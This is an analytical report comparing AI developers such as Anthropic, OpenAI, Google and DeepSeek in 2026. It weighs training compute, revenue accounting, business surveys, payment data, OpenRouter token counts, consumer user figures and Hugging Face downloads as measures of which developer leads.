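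Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the law's threshold. Public estimates had typically been too high; one outside guess for Mythos was about 10^27. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who published the same disclosure, said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, not only from more computing power, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

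A simplified formula shows why this weakens compute as a measure:

effective compute = operations × algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose one hypothetical developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations with an efficiency of 1, and another uses 0.8 × 10^26 with an efficiency of 3. The second is ahead, with an effective compute of 2.4 × 10^26, although it used less than half as many operations. Outsiders can estimate operations from a company's chips, but they can't see its algorithms. METR's work partly supports Kaplan's account. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR staff, who had seen Anthropic's training data, were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

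There are several reasons not to abandon compute altogether. First, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic's statement covers only "most" Claude models, so the Mythos and Fable models could have used more than 10^26 operations. Those are Anthropic's strongest models, so compute might still separate them from the rest of its range.

The effects of algorithms and compute are also hard to separate. Many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a technique might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A developer with little compute could not get the full benefit of such a technique even if it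 knew how to implement it. Davidson thinks this effect only slightly inflates the companies' own estimates of algorithmic progress, because they probably measure that progress every few months.

The compute for one model also leaves out the experiments behind it. A company's total spending includes them, and it is growing quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Total spending may be a better guide to which developers can stay at the frontier than the size of any one training run, but it also covers the cost of serving customers.

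To address the legal problem, McCandlish proposes lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations and having regulators also consider capabilities and the pace of research. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic has no access to its rivals' figures, so this belief is a claim to lead that outsiders can't test.

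## Revenue: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Companies must disclose their revenue before selling shares to the public, which gives it an advantage over training compute and in-house test scores as a measure of which developer leads. Anthropic disclosed its revenue on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and a week later added its results for July to September, when revenue was $17 billion. Figures for OpenAI come mostly from leaks, and The Next Web reported about $10 billion for the same quarter.

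### Filed, annualized and leaked figures

The most reliable of these numbers is quarterly revenue from a securities filing, which is what a company earned from customers over three months under standard accounting rules. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $16,956 million in the third quarter, $11,555 million in the second and $1,382 million a year earlier. Auditors had not yet checked these quarterly accounts, but investors can sue over false statements in a filing, so companies take care to be accurate.

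Companies choose their own formula for annualized revenue, also called the run rate. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, quotes Anthropic's:

run rate = 13 × (usage revenue in the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription revenue).

Annualizing revenue from a 28-day period means multiplying it by 13, which covers 364 days. Each period contains four of every weekday, so an extra weekend in a month doesn't make revenue look weak. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from tokens, so usage matters more to it than subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The company's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026). Multiplying its third-quarter revenue by four gives only $67.8 billion.

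Leaked figures can be of either kind, and outsiders often can't tell how a company calculated them. They can still be accurate. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) gives the press figure for Anthropic's third quarter as $16.8 billion, which turned out to be less than 1 percent too low. A leak about OpenAI's annualized revenue that autumn was much less accurate.

### When Anthropic passed OpenAI

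| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | Nearly $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | About $5.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | Probably under $10 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |

OpenAI's revenue was almost three times Anthropic's in 2025, according to leaked audited accounts cited by Cape Fear Advisors. OpenAI was still ahead in early 2026. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a marketplace for shares in private companies, repeats The Information's estimate that OpenAI's first-quarter revenue was $5.7 billion.

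Anthropic's revenue probably passed OpenAI's in the second quarter. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was lower than Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, so Anthropic was already ahead by the end of June unless OpenAI's sales fell over the summer. Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*) and 47 percent in the third.

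### One $100 sale, two revenue figures

Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which collects the payment and keeps a share. Under accounting rules, a developer that controls the service and is responsible for delivering it counts as the principal and books the whole price as revenue. Otherwise it books only what it receives. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud provider keeps $16, the developer books $100 as the principal or $84 otherwise.

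| | Booked in full (gross) | Booked net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Partner's share, as an expense | $16 | $0 |
| Other costs (invented) | $63 | $63 |
| Profit | $21 | $21 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 21% | 25% |

Gross accounting gives a developer higher reported revenue and a lower reported profit margin than net accounting, but the developer's cash is the same under both.

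Anthropic books such sales in full. The $16 in the example is close to the actual figure for 2025. Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's sales through them that year, or $351 million, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which draws on Reuters. These sales made up about 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue, up from 11 percent in 2023. OpenAI told investors and staff that this treatment inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it follows the rules and is the principal in these sales.

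In September 2026 the press widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. In October, Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* gave a much lower figure for the same month. According to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, the $70 billion counted partner sales in full because investors had wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales, so the lower figure does not mean that its business had shrunk.

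OpenAI's partners must have kept at least 29 percent of the sales made through them, because their shares came to $20 billion and OpenAI's sales totaled $70 billion. They probably kept far more, since ChatGPT subscriptions account for a good part of that total. If they had kept only 16 percent, their $20 billion would have required $125 billion of sales through partners. So a $100 sale through a partner was worth much less to OpenAI than to Anthropic, and counting both at $100 hides the difference.

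The next table shows third-quarter revenue on each basis. The adjusted figures are rough estimates, based on the assumptions that Anthropic's partners took 7.6 percent of its total revenue, as in 2025, and that OpenAI's September ratio of 70 to 50 held throughout the quarter.

| Basis | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As each company books it | $17.0 billion | $10 billion | 70% |
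| Both net | About $15.7 billion | $10 billion | About 57% |
| Both gross | $17.0 billion | About $14 billion | About 21% |

Anthropic led on every basis. Net accounting could have reversed the order only if partners had kept 41 percent of all Anthropic's revenue, including what it sold directly. The date Anthropic took the lead is less certain under gross accounting, because OpenAI's gross revenue in the second quarter could have been higher than Anthropic's $11.6 billion. In that case, Anthropic took the lead in the third quarter rather than the second.

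### One month times twelve

An annualized figure equals next year's revenue only if sales stay the same. A hypothetical company that earns $1 billion in January and grows by 15 percent a month would earn $4.65 billion in December, which is $56 billion annualized. Its actual revenue for the year would be $29 billion.

| Monthly growth in the following year | Revenue in that year |
|---|---|
| 15% | $155 billion |
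| 0% | $56 billion |
| −5% | $41 billion |

While the company is growing, its run rate is higher than its sales over the past year and lower than its sales over the next. Once growth stops, the run rate still exceeds the past year's sales but matches the next year's. Investors who had expected $155 billion in revenue then get $56 billion, even though the run rate hasn't fallen.

The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI said it was growing rapidly. At that rate, the fourth quarter would bring in $12.5 billion. With $5.7 billion in the first quarter, at most $10 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third, revenue for 2026 would total about $38 billion, a quarter less than the annualized figure.

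A $50 billion run rate implies about $4.2 billion in revenue for September, which leaves only $5.8 billion for July and August together. Either OpenAI's September revenue was about 40 percent above its average for the previous two months, or the company calculates its run rate from something other than a month's recorded revenue.

Anthropic's trend is also hard to extrapolate. Its quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Cape Fear Advisors calculated in late October that revenue over the next year would be about $82 billion if the slowdown continued and at least $193 billion at any of the growth rates it had measured. By the end of that month the run rate had reached $81 billion, so the low forecast would now be right only if growth stopped almost completely. Anthropic warned that growth might slow sharply, according to Ehsan.

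### Losses and spending commitments

A developer can also raise its sales by spending more than it earns, for example by selling below cost or giving part of its service away. In the third quarter, Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion, or about $1.03 per dollar of revenue. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web, so it spent about $2.09 per dollar of revenue. Adjusted figures leave out items such as pay in shares, and Anthropic made a 15 percent profit on its own adjusted measure.

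The difference is partly due to ChatGPT's free users. About eleven in twelve of its weekly users don't pay, and their use adds to costs but not to revenue. However, operating losses also include research on future models, and neither company's figures separate research from the cost of serving users well enough to show how much of its revenue depended on running at a loss. In 2025 Anthropic lost more relative to its sales than OpenAI did, over $8 billion on $4.6 billion compared with about $21 billion on $13 billion.

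Much of Anthropic's improvement came from earning more per dollar spent on computing. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that this figure rose from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025 to a little over $2 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, then a loss of $567 million, mainly because it rented $5 billion of computing power at short notice, which costs more than renting on long contracts. It also recorded a $2 billion expense for matching employees' charitable donations.

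Anthropic's much larger net losses are a poor measure of its business because they are mostly accounting charges. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including a $94 billion accounting adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. When the company's value rises, the notes become worth more, and accounting rules record the increase as a loss. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports a similar charge of $34 billion within the $42 billion loss for 2025.

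The spending commitments are a more serious risk. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing, and $70 billion of that falls due within twelve months. If revenue stayed at the annualized $81 billion of late October, those payments would leave about $11 billion for everything else. Anthropic could cover a shortfall for a while, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) also counts $213.8 billion of the commitments as conditional or open to termination by one side.

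Customers have made no matching promise and can leave at any time, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Two customers each accounted for 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so its run rate can fall quickly if one of them switches to another developer.

### Developers that revenue rankings miss

Google and Meta don't publish model sales figures comparable to Anthropic's. Google builds Gemini into its search engine, office software and cloud services, and Meta uses its models in its ad-funded social networks. Better models may increase revenue from all these products without the increase being reported separately. Google ranked first on Arena's text board in November 2026, but it has no clear place in a ranking by model revenue.

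Some of Google's revenue also comes from Anthropic. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud, and Google keeps a share of Claude sales made through Google. Strong Claude sales therefore help Google's cloud business grow, whatever customers think of Gemini.

The same problem is worse for xAI, which now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX under two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That would be about $9.3 billion a quarter, close to OpenAI's quarterly revenue. None of it would come from people choosing xAI's Grok models, so anyone using SpaceX's AI revenue to judge xAI would have to subtract it.

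Revenue understates how much Chinese developers' models are used, because these developers charge so little. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 costs less than a tenth as much per token as Claude Fable 5, so Z.ai would have to sell more than ten times as many tokens to earn the same amount. It also earns nothing when others run its open-weight models. Moonshot AI had the third-best model among developers on Epoch's index in September 2026, but the index doesn't measure sales.

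### Whether better models bring in more money

Customers who pay large bills have more reason to choose carefully than people who vote on a website. In the year to September 2026, over 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue, up from 950 a year earlier. Customers it already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Such large increases are hard to explain unless the models were useful.

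More spending doesn't always mean customers prefer a model, however. Agents use many more tokens than chatbots, so a customer's bill can grow because the work has changed. Revenue also depends on prices. Anthropic earns as much from one Intelligence Index task on Claude Fable 5.2 as OpenAI does from about 28 on GPT-6.2 Sol. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52 percent instead of 47.

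There is some evidence that good models come before sales. Models that Anthropic released in the six months to 30 September earned over 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Customers evidently adopt new models fast, and a developer that stopped releasing them would put most of its income at risk. But many of these customers were moving from older Claude models, so the figure doesn't show how many switched from a rival because Claude had improved.

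Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in 2025, although Epoch's method placed its best model about eight months behind GPT-5 in general capability. Its models were stronger at software engineering than their general scores suggested, and much of the new revenue came from that work. Claude Code, its programming agent, went on general sale in mid-2025 and reached $1 billion of annualized revenue within six months, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. By February 2026 it had passed $2.5 billion. In this case, an advantage in one paid use came before the sales, while the general ranking would have favored OpenAI.

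Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, even though it had the highest-scoring model on the Intelligence Index for most of that time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to a temporary decline in the practical quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals', and mentions users' dislike of three Opus models, concerns about how Fable handles customers' data, and OpenAI's impressive GPT-6 Astra. Astra came out only in September, so it can't explain a slow July or August. It might explain the jump that OpenAI's September figure implies, but a seasonal dip in business use over the summer, which Mowshowitz also mentions, would produce a similar pattern at both companies.

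## Usage shares: business surveys, token counts and consumer users

Revenue depends partly on prices, so surveys of which models businesses buy, token counts, and estimates of how many people use chatbots are meant to measure use more directly. In autumn 2026, Anthropic led two widely quoted counts of business customers, DeepSeek led in tokens on the routing service OpenRouter, and OpenAI led by a wide margin among consumers.

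### Two investors' surveys

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveys business buyers every year. For its 2025 report, a research firm questioned 495 people who make decisions about AI at US companies. From their answers, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on model APIs had fallen from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent, while Anthropic's had risen from 12 to 40 percent and Google's from 7 to 21 percent.

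These shares come from survey respondents' reports of what proportion of their AI workloads ran on each model, not from invoices. Menlo weighted the answers by the size of each company's application, compared the result with published financial figures, and treated it as an approximate share of dollars.

For an earlier report, from July 2025, Menlo Ventures asked about 150 people the same kind of question but presented the answers as shares of usage. A footnote explained that they were not shares of spending. Anthropic had 32 percent, OpenAI 25 percent and Google 20 percent. Anthropic's 40 percent in the later report is a share of estimated spending. Claude models tend to be expensive, so part of the rise from 32 to 40 percent may come from the change of measure.

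OpenAI's share probably fell mainly because the market was growing quickly and much of the new work, especially programming, went to Claude, rather than because many customers left. In the July survey, only 11 percent of companies had switched developers in the past year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same developer.

Another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, published almost the opposite result in January 2026, based on a survey of 100 senior executives at companies among the world's 2,000 largest. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reported that OpenAI received about 56 percent of these companies' spending on models. OpenAI's models were in production use at 78 percent of the companies and Anthropic's at 44 percent.

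Menlo's survey put Anthropic first and Andreessen Horowitz's put OpenAI first. Each firm has invested in the company that came first in its survey. Both disclose the investment, though Andreessen Horowitz doesn't give the size of its stake.

### Why the surveys disagree

The two figures for OpenAI are 29 points apart, which chance alone can't explain. In a random sample of 100 companies, a result of 56 percent could be off by about ten points either way, and with 495 respondents a result of 27 percent could be off by about four. But neither sample is random, and Andreessen Horowitz warns that its respondents may come disproportionately from companies that are advanced in their use of AI.

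Menlo's shares cover only API use, which leaves out subscriptions such as ChatGPT for businesses, while Wang and colleagues asked executives about all their companies' uses of models. In the executives' answers, OpenAI led in general-purpose chatbots, knowledge management and customer support, and Anthropic led in software development and data analysis. If the executives counted ChatGPT subscriptions as spending on models, OpenAI's share would be higher than in a count of API use alone.

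The samples differ as well. Andreessen Horowitz left out startups, including the makers of AI programming tools, which buy a lot of model access through APIs. Menlo accounts for startups' applications in its weights. An example with invented numbers shows how both surveys could be right. Suppose large companies spend $100 on models, with $56 going to OpenAI and $20 to Anthropic. Startups also spend $100, with $10 going to OpenAI and $60 to Anthropic. Anthropic then has 40 percent of the whole market and OpenAI 33 percent, although OpenAI has 56 percent among large companies.

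It is harder to tell how much the investors' interests affected the results. Both firms hired outside companies to find or question the respondents, but an investor still decides what to ask, which companies qualify and which result goes in the headline. These decisions can favour the company it invested in without anyone making up numbers. Counting API spending and including startups suits Anthropic, while surveying only very large companies suits OpenAI.

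Anthropic's accounts offer a partial check on Menlo's figures. Tully and colleagues estimated that businesses spent $12.5 billion on model APIs in 2025, so Anthropic's 40 percent share would be $5 billion. But Anthropic's entire revenue for the year, including subscriptions, was nearly $4.6 billion. Either the share or the total was therefore too high, unless Menlo meant the rate of spending at the end of the year. The error is too small to explain the gap between the two surveys.

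A different survey question can put a third company, Google, first. In a September 2026 survey of 102 respondents, VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that 68 percent of companies with AI in production used Google, against 41 percent for OpenAI. The Google figure combines its Gemini models with Google Cloud, so a company that only rents Google's computers counts as a user. In August, VentureBeat had asked a different group of companies which platform they mainly used to coordinate their AI agents. Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026) reports that OpenAI came first with 33 percent, followed by Google with 24 and Anthropic with 11. The leader changed in every wave of that survey from spring to August, as the sample changed.

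### What companies pay for

Payment records avoid some of the problems with surveys because they don't rely on memory or estimates. Ramp, which provides company cards and bill-payment software to tens of thousands of businesses, publishes a monthly index of the share of these customers that pay each AI developer.

| Month in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |
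| June | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The January figures in Kharazian's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) support Andreessen Horowitz's count of customers. Ramp found that 1.8 times as many businesses paid OpenAI as paid Anthropic, about the same as Wang and colleagues' ratio of 78 to 44. Anthropic moved ahead in April, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. The executives Andreessen Horowitz surveyed had instead predicted that OpenAI would have 53 percent of the market in 2026 and Anthropic 18 percent, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*.

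Changes in the companies' ranking are more reliable than changes in their shares. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that Anthropic gained 1.4 points in June and OpenAI lost 0.1. Nearly all the rise between April and June must therefore have come in May, when each company would have gained about seven points. A change in Ramp's method seems more likely than a surge in new customers at both companies at once.

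The index excludes free tools, employees' personal accounts and the many large companies that manage their spending elsewhere. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes that the index measures how many companies pay a developer, not how much they pay. A business with one $20 subscription counts as much as one that spends millions.

Business spending on AI is extremely concentrated. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 1 percent of Ramp's businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic receive from all businesses on Ramp. In October, the median company in that top group spent $10,200 per employee on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median company overall. A random survey of 400 companies would include about four from the top 1 percent, so if one of them changed supplier, the estimated shares of spending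 could move considerably.

Many companies buy from both developers, so Ramp's percentages are not market shares and can add up to more than 100. In October, 56.8 percent of Ramp's businesses paid for some AI product. The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 percent, so at least 28.6 percent of businesses, or about half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both.

Kharazian also found that xAI, which Ramp lists as SpaceXAI, reached 6.3 percent of businesses in October, up 2.2 points in a month, the fastest growth of any developer. Marshall reports that OpenAI's Astra overtook Anthropic's Fable in September on a Ramp chart of spending by model, although Ramp's index showed Anthropic ahead in customers that month.

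Menlo's next survey ranks the developers in the same order as Ramp's records. The polling company Morning Consult conducted it in September 2026, questioning nearly 400 US decision-makers. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that they controlled over $4 billion of AI spending, an average of at least $10 million each. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts Anthropic at 55 percent of business spending on APIs, OpenAI at 31 percent and Google at 9 percent. Ramp's records make Anthropic's first place more credible, but they provide little evidence about its 24-point lead, because they cover a different set of companies and count customers instead of dollars.

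### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter gives programmers access to hundreds of models through a single API. A programmer chooses a model for each request, and OpenRouter forwards it and counts the tokens. It publishes weekly totals by model, which journalists often use to measure how popular models are worldwide.

Chinese models have grown very quickly on OpenRouter. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion of the platform's tokens, found that Chinese open-weight models had as little as 1.2 percent of weekly use in late 2024 and nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025, averaging about 13 percent over the year studied. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that in the week of 7 to 13 September 2026, Chinese models handled 61.2 trillion of 127 trillion tokens, or 48 percent, and US models handled 21.8 trillion.

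Ten weeks later, the total had risen to 210 trillion tokens. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six of the nine most used models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion tokens, or 53 percent of the total. The true Chinese share must be higher, because this figure leaves out Chinese models below ninth place. The three US models in the top nine handled 19 trillion, or 9 percent. The remaining 38 percent went through less used models, and it isn't clear how that share divides between countries, but Chinese models would still lead even if all of it went through American ones.

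Most of the Chinese total came from DeepSeek. Its V4.1 Flash model and a later version of it handled about 80 trillion tokens, according to 陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, an article on a Chinese state news site. Z.ai's highest-ranked model handled 12 trillion and Tencent's 10 trillion.

OpenRouter's customers are unlike the businesses in Menlo's survey. Marshall notes that they are mainly developers and individual users, that more than half of the use comes from outside the United States, and that large companies usually buy models on negotiated contracts or from a cloud provider. Among Ramp's AI customers, only 5.8 percent paid for any platform of this type in June 2026. Those businesses spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the typical AI customer, and 96 percent of them also paid OpenAI, Anthropic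 or both. Most seem to have added cheaper models for some of their work rather than replaced American ones.

Token counts measure how much text models process, not how many people use them. Menlo reports that agents account for 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, about seven times the share from people using models directly. A developer's total can therefore rise quickly without any new users. OpenRouter's counts exclude requests sent straight to a developer, which include nearly everything people type into ChatGPT, and requests to open-weight models that companies run on their own computers.

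### Tokens against dollars

A model with low prices can rank first by tokens used but last by dollars spent. The two models in this table are invented, and their prices are averages over input and output tokens.

| Invented model | Tokens in a week | Price per million tokens | Spending | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 80 trillion | $0.25 | $20 million | 80% | 20% |
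| Premium | 20 trillion | $4.00 | $80 million | 20% | 80% |

Budget processes four times as many tokens as Premium and earns a quarter as much revenue. If its developer halves the price and use rises by half, Budget processes 120 trillion tokens and earns $15 million. Its share of tokens rises to 86 percent while its share of spending falls to 16 percent, so news reports could accurately describe either success or decline.

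Something similar happened in US businesses between September 2025 and September 2026. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), which summarises Menlo's survey, reports that open-weight models rose from 11 to 19 percent of the tokens businesses used but fell from 6 to 4 percent of their spending on models. The average price of open-weight models dropped by about two thirds over the year, to $0.13 per million tokens, against about $0.70 for closed models. At those prices, 19 million open-weight tokens cost about $2.50 and 81 million closed-model tokens cost about $57, which is consistent with open-weight models' 4 percent share of spending.

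Chinese models received 89 percent of US business spending on open-weight models, and Moonshot AI's Kimi alone received 61 percent. Open-weight models made up only 4 percent of total model spending, so the Chinese share of the total was about 3.6 percent. On OpenRouter, by contrast, Chinese models handled more than half of all tokens.

American models also do better on OpenRouter when ranked by spending. The largest category by spending is writing and changing software, with 16.2 percent of the total. 陈 reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 percent of the spending in that category and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 percent. Claude was not among the four most used models by tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic have been competing for first place in overall spending. In the week of 7 September, customers spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since February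 2024, according to Marshall.

Token counts show which models programmers choose when cost matters and how much routine work cheap models can take over, while spending shows which models people will pay extra for, usually to get better quality on difficult tasks. If leading means having the most capable model, spending is the better guide, although a developer can also charge more because it has a trusted brand or a long contract.

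### Consumers

OpenAI clearly leads among the general public. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in December 2025, and a year later ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion.

That is hard to compare with other companies' figures because OpenAI publishes weekly users, while Google and Meta have usually published monthly ones. Someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but appears in only about one of every four weekly counts. An app that 100 million people open once a month would therefore have 100 million monthly users and roughly 23 million weekly ones. An app that 60 million people open every day would have 60 million of each, so it would rank below the first app by monthly users but above it by weekly users.

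Companies also differ in what they count as using a chatbot. Meta built its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, where people can use it without installing a separate app. In May 2025, Meta announced that Meta AI had a billion monthly users across its apps, long before ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users. Many of the people Meta counted may have typed only one question into a search bar.

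Outside estimates at least apply the same rule to every product. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026) used data from Similarweb, Sensor Tower and YipitData for August 2026. ChatGPT's website had about twice as many visits as Gemini's and six times as many as Claude's. On mobile phones, ChatGPT had 2.5 times as many monthly users as Gemini and 14 times as many as Claude. In the United States, it had about three times as many paying subscribers as either of them. Moore works for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, but the gaps are so large that an investor's judgement probably did not change the order.

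Moore's rankings include only products in which generative AI is central, so they leave out Meta AI inside WhatsApp and Gemini inside Google's search engine. They are also a weak guide to China. The chatbot Doubao, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, and Alibaba's Qwen app have most of their users there, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in the country. A worldwide ranking therefore compares Chinese and American products that mostly don't compete for the same people. App-tracking firms probably also have less complete data on Chinese phones, because Google's app store isn't available on them.

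Consumers also use chatbots less intensively than the totals suggest. Nearly half of US consumers say they use AI, but only a quarter use it every day, and 4.5 percent had a personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August. The top tenth of spenders accounted for about half of the spending Moore observed, and they mostly bought tools for programming, productivity and creative work. Claude is stronger among these top spenders than its number of users suggests. It overtook Gemini in paying US subscribers earlier in 2026 despite having far fewer users.

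### The leader on each count

| What is counted | Date | Leader | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses' spending on model APIs | September 2026 | Anthropic | 55%, OpenAI 31% | Menlo Ventures |
| Very large companies' spending on models | Published January 2026 | OpenAI | About 56%, all others 44% | Wang and colleagues |
| Share of Ramp's businesses that pay | October 2026 | Anthropic | 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6% | Kharazian |
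| Main platform for companies' agents | August 2026 | OpenAI | 33%, Google 24% | Marshall |
| Models or cloud in production use | September 2026 | Google | 68%, OpenAI 41% | VentureBeat |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | 16–22 November 2026 | DeepSeek | At least 38%, no US model above 5% | 陈 |
| Spending on software work on OpenRouter, by model | November 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 22%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 10.1% | 陈 |
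| Visits to chatbot websites | August 2026 | OpenAI | About 2 times Gemini | Moore |
| Monthly users of mobile apps | August 2026 | OpenAI | 2.5 times Gemini | Moore |
| Paying US consumers | August 2026 | OpenAI | About 3 times Claude or Gemini | Moore |

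## Downloads of open-weight models

Revenue figures and token counts leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own computers, so downloads are the usual substitute. Most download figures come from Hugging Face, which hosted almost three million public models in August 2026. Alibaba leads comfortably in downloads.

### What counts as a download

A large model on Hugging Face can consist of dozens of files, so the site normally counts requests for just one of them, a short description of the model's structure. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for that file counts, even one that asks only for the file's details. Programs that load models often send such a request each time they start, to check for a newer version. Restarting a program can therefore count as a download even when the model is already on the machine.

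Hugging Face doesn't merge repeated requests from one user when it counts model downloads, according to its *Publisher Analytics*. For datasets, it counts everything that one IP address fetches within five minutes as a single download (*Datasets Download Stats*).

Automated systems can greatly inflate download counts. Suppose 20 programmers each save their work ten times a day, and every save starts a test that loads a small model on five fresh machines. That makes 1,000 downloads a day, or about 250,000 in a working year, all from one customer. Download counts can just as easily understate use, because a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of people from its own copy adds only one download.

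Download counters can also be unreliable. In June 2026 a user noticed that the all-time download total for one small Qwen model had fallen from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days. Hugging Face staff replied that they knew about the issue and were working on it (*downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, 2026).

Download counts exclude closed models, however many people use them. Google's total therefore includes Gemma but not Gemini, and OpenAI's includes its GPT-OSS models but not ChatGPT.

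### When Chinese models overtook American ones

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks downloads of about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. It leaves out image generators and small tools for search or classification, which can dominate download counts, and filters unexplained spikes out of the data up to July 2025. It assigns each model to the region where its developer is headquartered. By this count, Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025.

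| Developers' region | Total downloads, March 2025 | Total downloads, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1,150 million |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

China's lead in downloads comes from Alibaba, whose Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total. Without Qwen, Chinese models would have had about 208 million downloads, less than a third of the American total. Lambert had already written in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* that newer developers such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai looked like "a rounding error" in these figures. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

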